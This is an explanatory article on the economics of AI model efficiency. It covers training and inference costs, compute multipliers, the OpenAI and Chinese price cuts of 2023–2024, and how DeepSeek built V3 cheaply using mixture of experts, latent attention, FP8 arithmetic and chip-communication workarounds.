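# Efficiency competition among AI developers after low-cost model releases

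## What AI models cost and what efficiency changes

AI developers compete on the quality of their models and on how cheaply they can build and run a model of a given quality. Competition over cost intensifies after a low-cost release, which is a model close to the frontier (the most capable models of the day, and the laboratories that build them) that reportedly took far less money to train than its rivals, or that sells for far less. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a reported training cost of under $6 million. After a low-cost release, competing laboratories have to decide whether to move researchers onto finding their own savings and whether to keep paying for larger models. A cost shock is a release that makes rivals or investors revise what they think a capable model should cost.

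People in these debates use "cost" to mean several different sums, which can differ by a factor of twenty for the same model.

### Training, inference and chip-hours

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. To train it, the developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training begins with pretraining on vast amounts of text. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time a user asks a question.

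Models read and write text in tokens, each about a word or less. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, many customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pay by the token, while individuals can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription. The cost of a job depends on both the token price and the number of tokens used, so a model with a higher token price can cost less per task. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and needs five million for a job costs $5, while one that charges $3 per million and needs only one million costs $3.

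Compute, the processing work that chips do, is usually priced by the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price of each. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's spending, estimated that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low end of both ranges gives 86 million chip-hours and the high end gives 396 million. At a typical rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $173 million and $792 million.

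Outsiders often know only how many arithmetic operations a run took. They can still estimate its cost, with a conversion that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

A hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 11 million chip-hours if the chips averaged a quarter of that peak. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15 to 35 per cent of peak in pretraining and prices from $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the cost of the same run between $12 million and $56 million. Published estimates of training costs are uncertain in this way even when everyone agrees on the number of operations.

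When a company trains a model on chips it owns, its hardware cost is the value the chips lose during the run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value in a year as better ones appear. On that basis, it estimates that the hardware and energy for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million. It estimates that buying the hardware outright cost $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer would have to raise to attempt the run. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on the chips' lost value.

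### What a final training run leaves out

The final training run is the run that produces the released model. Gregory Allen pointed out in his *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 covers only the pretraining stage of this run.

Before a final training run, a laboratory pays for compute to run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic training data, and train models that fail or are never released. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Roughly $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. These estimates rely on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.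 Epoch AI also had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread part of its research costs.

Better records became available in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong and had to publish accounts. Denain and Wu compared the accounts with estimates of what it took to train the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose compute is hard to estimate; without that model, it falls to about 12 per cent. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual processing than of the spending.

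Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller gap, in which developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final run. They estimated the cost of developing one model at a time, largely from records of GPT-3 and other models of its generation. Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research, including work that led to no product. The company-wide figure is more useful for judging what it takes to stay in business as a frontier laboratory.

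Compute is not the whole bill either. For four models, among them GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including the shares they receive as pay, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost. Energy took 2 to 6 per cent. Epoch AI drew this breakdown from the two Chinese companies' accounts, in millions of dollars:

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
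|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research and development compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |

If Denain and Wu's shares hold for these months, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of MiniMax's expenses and about 7 per cent of Z.ai's. Anthropic is far larger, but compute was also only part of its operating expenses in 2025, at $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters).

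The split matters for competition because a follower may not need to repeat the exploration. Denain and Wu write that it can learn from the leaders through publications and rumours, by training on data that frontier models generate, by working backwards from a model's behaviour, or just by knowing that something is possible. A company that does this should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

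### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has both inside knowledge and a stake in how people see a low-cost rival. Multipliers compound, so three independent improvements of 1.2x together give about 1.7x.

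Suppose a laboratory has $100 million for a training run and finds a way to train twice as efficiently. It can now train a model as good as its old one for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million on a model that would previously have cost $200 million. Researchers multiply a laboratory's compute by its efficiency gain and call the product its effective compute. If the laboratory chooses the smaller run, it can keep the $50 million it saves or spend it on more experiments, which OpenAI has likened to having more compute for research.

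Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave names to the two sides of this. Under the access effect, a given capability takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given sum buys a more capable model, and the richest developers go further than anyone could before. The balance between rivals depends on who has the improvement. Let Lab A have $100 million and Lab B $50 million, and measure each one's model by what it would have cost to train before the 2x improvement:

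| Who has the improvement | Lab A's model | Lab B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $50 million |
| Both | $200 million | $100 million |
| Only Lab B | $100 million | $100 million |
| Only Lab A | $200 million | $50 million |

When both labs have the efficiency improvement, Lab B reaches Lab A's old level and Lab A moves ahead by the same ratio as before. Lab B matches Lab A only while it alone has the improvement. Pilz and colleagues add that where quality has a ceiling, extra effective compute gains the leader almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s.

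The gain from an efficiency improvement can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at thirty times that size. A laboratory that measures a 2x gain in a small test therefore cannot be sure of getting it in a $100 million run and has to pay for tests at sizes in between, which is one reason research uses so much compute.

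Training costs also fall because chips improve. A chip that does twice the work per dollar halves the cost of the same number of operations. A low reported training cost may therefore reflect better chips, fewer operations, or both.

### Price, cost and margin

A model's price is what users pay, and its inference cost is what the developer spends to serve them. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost. If three companies each sell a million tokens for $1 and spend 20 cents, 80 cents and $2 to serve them, their margins are 80 per cent, 20 per cent and minus 100 per cent. Customers comparing prices would see no difference between them. If the first company halved its price, its margin would fall to 60 per cent, though its efficiency would not have changed.

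AI companies sometimes sell below cost. Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was minus 94 per cent, according to figures from The Information cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, meaning it spent about $1.94 on servers for each dollar it took in. Its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares, reported revenue of $16.29 billion and serving costs of $2.38 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated from these figures that 85 per cent of revenue remained after serving costs, up from 12 per cent a year earlier.

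Greater efficiency may explain some of that rise. But demand also exceeded the compute Anthropic had, and the company had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so revenue could climb while spending on chips stayed largely fixed. The 85 per cent margin reported by Tom's Hardware falls to 66 per cent after partner fees and marketing. Gross margin also excludes training and research, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months, Hindustan Times reported. A low token price is therefore weak evidence of a low inference cost and even weaker evidence of a cheap training run, because the seller may be accepting a thin margin or a loss to win users.

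### Open weights and distillation

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Users of such a model skip the training cost, as Pilz and colleagues note, but still pay for inference. Any hosting company can sell access to it, and since the hosts have no training bill to recover, competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of inference. Developers who keep their parameters private then find it hard to charge much more for a model of similar quality. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that leading companies must keep building better models or compete on services around them.

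Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student to reproduce its answers. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. The cost of training the student does not include the cost of training the teacher. Developers can also distill a model without its owner's consent. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

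### Two questions about rivals

The prospect that a rival will find savings first may change what laboratories work on. In the table of two labs, Lab A loses its lead if only Lab B has the improvement, which gives Lab A a reason to look for savings even when it can afford larger models. But laboratories look for savings anyway, because the same 2x improvement helps both a company that wants a cheaper model and one that wants a better model. Efficiency research that follows a rival's cheap release may therefore have been under way long before. Records of how companies divide their compute would help show whether competition changed their priorities, but these are scarce. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

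Cost shocks can raise or lower spending at the frontier. If a better model would earn the laboratory with $100 million little, it has reason to keep the $50 million. If a better model is worth more than it costs to train, the laboratory will spend the whole budget and perhaps ask investors for more. Cheaper models may also attract so much extra use, which economists call rebound, that total spending on inference rises. Capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, is the most visible evidence, but it responds slowly. Companies that buy capacity a year or more ahead, as Anthropic does, will still be paying for earlier contracts in the months after a cheap release.

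## Falling prices and growing training runs, 2022 to 2024

AI laboratories were weighing cheaper models against better ones for years before DeepSeek-V3, and from 2022 to 2024 they mostly pursued both. The price of using a model of a given quality fell steeply, while the largest training runs grew more expensive every year.

### Chinchilla and the fixed budget

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a better way to spend a fixed training budget. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

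C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer can spend the same C on a large model and a little text, or on a smaller model and more text. Most developers had chosen size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Earlier research had advised a developer with ten times the compute to build a model 5.5 times larger and to use only 1.8 times as much text.

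Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The A term shrinks as the model grows, and the B term shrinks as the training text grows. With compute C fixed, every added parameter means less text, so the best model size is the one at which shifting compute between parameters and text no longer lowers the loss. According to this formula and two other methods of analysis, model size and training text should grow about equally as compute increases. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. The common rule of thumb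 is 20 training tokens per parameter.

To check the result at full scale, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. The two runs show that Gopher was too big for its compute budget, but they leave the best ratio of parameters to training tokens uncertain.

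Hoffmann and colleagues used the discovery to train a stronger model than Gopher for the same money, though they could have matched Gopher for less. Their estimates also gave developers reasons to spend more, since a well-trained model of GPT-3's size would need 6.7 times Gopher's compute and a trillion-parameter model would need 221 times Gopher's compute.

Developers later deliberately moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a smaller model costs less to run for every answer.

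Total spending kept rising while prices fell. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

### OpenAI's price cuts

OpenAI cut its prices repeatedly in 2023 and 2024, usually by releasing a new model or version that cost less than the one before. These are its main list prices per million tokens:

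| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30.00 | $60.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, new version | $2.50 | $10.00 |

Between March 2023 and August 2024, the input price of OpenAI's main GPT-4 model fell to a twelfth of its original level and the output price to a sixth. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that the cheaper GPT‑4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. Prices for small models fell more steeply. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reported that the cost per token had fallen by 99 per cent since text-davinci-003, a weaker model from 2022. That model cost about $20 per million tokens, so the claim is accurate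 for input, but the output price fell by 97 per cent.

OpenAI credited its engineers with making its models cheaper to run. It launched GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1 March 2023 at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, and said in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that the cost of running ChatGPT had fallen 90 per cent since December. When it released GPT-4o, it described two years of work on efficiency at every layer of its systems. OpenAI published no cost figures that outsiders could use to check either statement. If both are right, one of the leading laboratories was already treating efficiency as a research priority in 2022.

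Competition also contributed to the price cuts. Willison (2024), a software developer who tracks model prices, noted that GPT-4o mini undercut rivals' two cheapest good models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku at $0.25 for input and $1.25 for output and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.35 and $0.70. The GPT-4o cut in August was reportedly also aimed at Google, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's GPT-4o updates*. Competition and falling costs are compatible explanations, because a company can only keep matching rivals' prices if its own costs fall.

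Over a longer period, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. It dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, the month of both GPT-4o's launch and a price war in China, so we can't tell from the date alone which mattered more. The median also falls whenever sellers add small, cheap models to their lists, even if the best models stay expensive. OpenAI's o1-pro, for example, cost $150 per million input tokens.

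### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) vouched for the document's authenticity but disagreed with it, and stressed that it was one employee's opinion. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had circulated it inside Google in early April.

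Sernau's argument started from LLaMA, a family of fairly small models that Meta had trained on a large amount of text. Meta launched it in February 2023, and someone leaked its parameters within about a week. Volunteers and university groups then adapted it with a method called LoRA, which stores changes in a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. An adaptation cost around $100 and took less than a day. Two of the resulting chatbots, Vicuna and Koala, cost $300 and $100. In more than half of comparisons, human judges preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to put more effort into small models that it could improve quickly, and to publish some of their parameters.

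The sums of $100 and $300 leave out most of the cost of these chatbots. Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA, and Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. The examples do show how cheaply a developer can build a similar chatbot once a strong base model and a better model's answers are available. The comparisons with ChatGPT also tested ordinary conversation, where a weaker model's shortcomings can be harder to notice than on difficult work. Pilz and colleagues noted that by the end of 2023, smaller models still scored well below GPT-4 on general benchmarks, although some beat it in niches such as finance and coding assistance.

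### What efficiency was expected to do for leaders and followers

In November 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown published their own account of who gains from efficiency, which was much more favourable to the leaders. They traced the access effect (cheaper entry) and the performance effect (better models for the same money) for three groups: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute. They first assumed that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets every improvement.

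Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each training run and a follower spends $25 million. A new capability, such as reliable translation of legal contracts, would cost $200 million to reach today, and the compute needed halves every year. The table measures each model by what it would have cost to train in year 0, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Cost of the capability | Leader's model | Follower's model | Leader's model if its budget doubles yearly |
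|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 25 | 800 | 200 | 6,400 |

The leader reaches the capability in year 1 and the follower in year 3. A university group with $1 million would reach it in year 8. In year 3, the leader's model is still ahead by a factor of four in effective compute, or 32 if the leader has kept doubling its budget.

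OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Meanwhile, OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, about twenty times the GPT-3 figure.

Pilz and colleagues therefore predicted that large investors would discover new capabilities first and face little competition over them for a while, and that smaller companies would face pressure to specialise. They expected leaders to widen the gap by raising their budgets faster than their rivals and by keeping their algorithmic advances secret. A leader whose advantage in quality was shrinking might still keep its customers by building its models into products they already used. They also listed conditions that would help followers: a ceiling on useful quality, quickly diminishing returns to compute, or a leader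 that publishes its parameters.

Sernau and Pilz's group could both be partly right, because they were answering different questions. The model of access and performance concerns what each developer can train, and a developer can stay ahead in capability while losing the power to charge much for anything but its newest model. The value of that lead depends on how many customers need the newest model. If last year's quality is enough for most of them, cheap followers take most of the market and the leader's extra spending earns little. If customers keep finding uses for better models, the leader can keep charging a premium. The access and performance model also assumes that efficiency improvements usually come from the biggest laboratories, which can hire the best researchers. It covers less fully the case of a small laboratory that finds large savings on its own.

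### The Chinese price war of May 2024

China had more than 200 large language models by May 2024, according to state media figures cited by Fortune (2024). Early that month DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor of V3, and charged about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens.

Much larger companies cut their prices over the following weeks. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Four hours later Baidu responded by making its Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite models free (KrASIA, *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*). The next day Tencent made Hunyuan-Lite free and cut the price of Hunyuan-Standard by almost 88 per cent for input and 50 per cent for output. The speech technology company iFlytek also lowered its prices that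 day (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*).

ByteDance priced Doubao just below V2 about a week after V2's release. The timing fits the widespread view that DeepSeek started the price war but doesn't prove it. Fortune described deep discounts as the usual tactic of China's biggest companies, which were already fighting price wars in e-commerce, consumer devices and electric cars, so ByteDance might have launched Doubao cheaply even without V2.

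The size of the cuts is also a poor measure of efficiency. KrASIA attributed the Chinese price reductions of 2023 to better engineering and larger scale, but Alibaba's costs could not have fallen by 97 per cent on the day it changed its price. Either it had been charging far more than Qwen-Long cost to run, or it had decided to accept a thin margin or a loss. Press comparisons also exaggerated the price differences between models. Verdict (2024) reported that Doubao was 99 per cent cheaper than other Chinese models, but it was 96 per cent cheaper than Qwen-Long had been before the cut and only about 20 per cent cheaper than V2.

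### Who stopped training large models

Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent could fund cheap models from their other businesses, but start-ups that mainly sold models lacked that income. In 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that two of the country's six best-known AI start-ups had scaled back their pretraining teams and moved towards applications. KrASIA's *Two of China's AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth* (2024) lists the six as Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), 01.AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot AI and Stepfun. 36Kr did not name the two, so their decisions cannot be compared with their prices or finances.

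The clearest case is 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, founded in 2023. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites a 36Kr report that the company laid off all its pretraining and infrastructure staff in mid-December 2024 and that Alibaba then offered them jobs. Unnamed sources told Yicai that Alibaba's cloud division had agreed a price for a pretraining team of about 60 people. Lee denied any sale. 01.AI and Alibaba announced a joint laboratory on 2 January 2025, and staff who had trained 01.AI's largest models moved there. 01.AI stopped competing on model size but planned to keep training smaller models that were faster and cheaper.

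Lee's explanations changed over a few months. In October 2024 he told TMTPost (2024) that the high cost of pretraining might leave fewer companies doing it, but that money and chips would not be a problem for any of the six start-ups with enough talent and determination. By January 2025 he cited limited access to chips and difficulty raising money, according to a summary of a report by Wallstreetcn (2025). He told 36Kr that a start-up could not survive by buying more chips to train large models (KrASIA, *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, 2025). 01.AI's 2024 revenue supports his claim. It was a little over 100 million yuan (about $14 million), roughly a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research compute alone in the first nine months of 2025.

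Low prices probably made this worse, since a company that earns less per token needs more users to recover the cost of training. Lee later said that only companies with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining a model, The Decoder reported. In December 2024 he had also said that 01.AI would refuse to take on loss-making business for publicity, possibly referring to the discounts. But prices cannot be the whole explanation. In late 2023, months before the price war, Lee told Osawa and Yang that he expected a shakeout among Chinese AI start-ups (*Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*). MiniMax and Zhipu also kept training their own large models despite facing the same competition.

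In early 2025 01.AI made DeepSeek's free models its main bet and turned to adapting them for clients in finance, gaming and law.

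## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1, and what they cost

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer, released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Both are open-weight, and DeepSeek explained in detail how it trained them. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, V3 tied with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025). In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16 per cent. Claude did better at repairing real software, completing 51 per cent of tasks to V3's 42 per cent, and at answering factual questions in English.

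A developer can make training cheaper by having the model do fewer operations, by making each operation cheaper, or by leaving the chips idle less often. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's work on all three, and on reducing the memory V3 needs to answer users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek tied each design decision to the limits of its chips.

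### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. In each of the model's 61 layers, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split the feed-forward step into 257 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores the other 256 for each token and uses the eight with the highest scores.

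In the formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, N counts only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. V3 therefore needed about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, or about one-eighteenth of what using all 671 billion on every token would have required. A model that used all 671 billion would probably be better than V3, so it is fairer to compare V3 with ordinary models that need at least as much compute. Before post-training, V3 scored 87.1 on the MMLU exam questions, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which uses all of its 72 billion parameters on every token, scored 85.0.

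The design reduces computation but not memory use, because anyone running V3 must keep all 671 billion parameters loaded. DeepSeek's own system for generating text used at least 320 chips at a time, and the company conceded that this could be a burden for small teams.

If a few experts receive most of the tokens during training, the others learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the number by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones. The number influenced which experts the model selected but not how much weight it gave their outputs.

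In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the usual penalty with its own method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5. The MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. For V3, DeepSeek kept a very weak version of the penalty as a safeguard.

### Multi-head latent attention

As a model writes an answer, it stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. With long documents, this cache fills the chips' memory and limits how many users they can serve.

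Standard attention with V3's dimensions would cache 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 keeps a compressed version of 512 numbers, plus 64 more that carry the token's position, and reconstructs the rest when it needs them. This makes the cache 57 times smaller. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 128,000-token document would take up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

The advantage over actual competitors is smaller, because other developers also shrink the cache, for example by letting several parts of the attention step share the same stored data. Compression may also lose information. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the method may reduce quality. DeepSeek had already used it in V2 and reported quality comparable to standard attention.

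### Eight-bit arithmetic

Laboratories commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in an eight-bit format called FP8, which halves the memory needed for the stored values and in theory doubles the speed of the calculation.

Calculating with eight-bit numbers risks rounding error because eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Before a calculation, the software scales the numbers to fit the available range. If one number is far larger than the rest, the scaling squeezes the others so close to zero that their differences disappear. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. For the data passing through the model, each group contains 128 numbers.

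Nvidia's H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it sums a long series of eight-bit products, and in one DeepSeek test the resulting error reached nearly 2 per cent. To reduce the error, DeepSeek's software moved the total into a more precise 32-bit store after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the master copy of the parameters, in higher precision.

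DeepSeek checked the method by training two smaller models in both eight-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on about a trillion tokens, and the loss differed by less than 0.25 per cent. Nobody has trained a 16-bit V3 for comparison, so the evidence at full size is indirect, namely that V3 performs well and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version during the run. Lambert notes that the practical gain was less than twofold because only part of the work ran in eight bits.

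### Multi-token prediction

In ordinary training, a model predicts only the next token at each point in a text. DeepSeek attached a module to V3 that also predicts the token after that, so the model learns more from the same text. The module adds roughly one layer of computation to V3's 61.

The quality gains were uneven. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while the MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6. These scores come from single training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

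DeepSeek can discard the module after training or use it to produce answers faster. The module drafts one token ahead, and the main model checks the draft while it works on the next step. The drafts were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time, so most steps yield two tokens. DeepSeek measured a 1.8-fold increase in speed. The main model replaces wrong drafts, so they waste a little work but do not harm the answer.

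### Slow links between chips

US export rules kept Nvidia from selling its H100 chip in China, so Nvidia made the H800, which has the same computing power but slower connections to other chips. Slow connections are a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models like V3. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and each token's data had to travel to its eight experts and back. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

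Connections between machines carried 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 inside a machine, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. The data crossed the slower connection once per machine and then reached the individual chips over the faster ones. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip send data for one batch of text while it computes on another.

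These measures had drawbacks. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for communication, and DualPipe kept two copies of the parameters in memory. The code was also specific to this hardware and hard to write. Lambert estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well.

### The published cost of V3

Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. Extending the length of text V3 can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Pretraining accounted for $5.328 million, so Allen was slightly wrong to tell Congress that the whole figure was for pretraining.

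The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek describes the chips as its own cluster. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu allow for, the same chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

V3's post-training seems remarkably cheap at $10,000. One reason is that DeepSeek could train V3 in mathematics, coding and logic on answers from an early, internal version of R1, a form of distillation. The cost given for V3 excludes the cost of that R1 version. DeepSeek tested the effect of this training on V2.5, the model before V3. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score rose from 74.6 to 83.2, while the average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. Longer answers cost more to generate, which offsets part of what a developer saves by training this way.

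### The comparison with Llama

Commentators often compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train it, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, on about the same amount of text. At $2 per chip-hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million.

The formula 6 × N × D shows where most of the gap comes from:

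| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Operations per chip-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

DeepSeek and Meta got about the same amount of useful work from each chip-hour, roughly a third of what the chip could do at its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Llama needed 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 because it uses 11 times as many parameters on each token. DeepSeek's work on eight-bit arithmetic and communication probably explains how it matched Meta despite slower connections and a design that sends much more data between chips.

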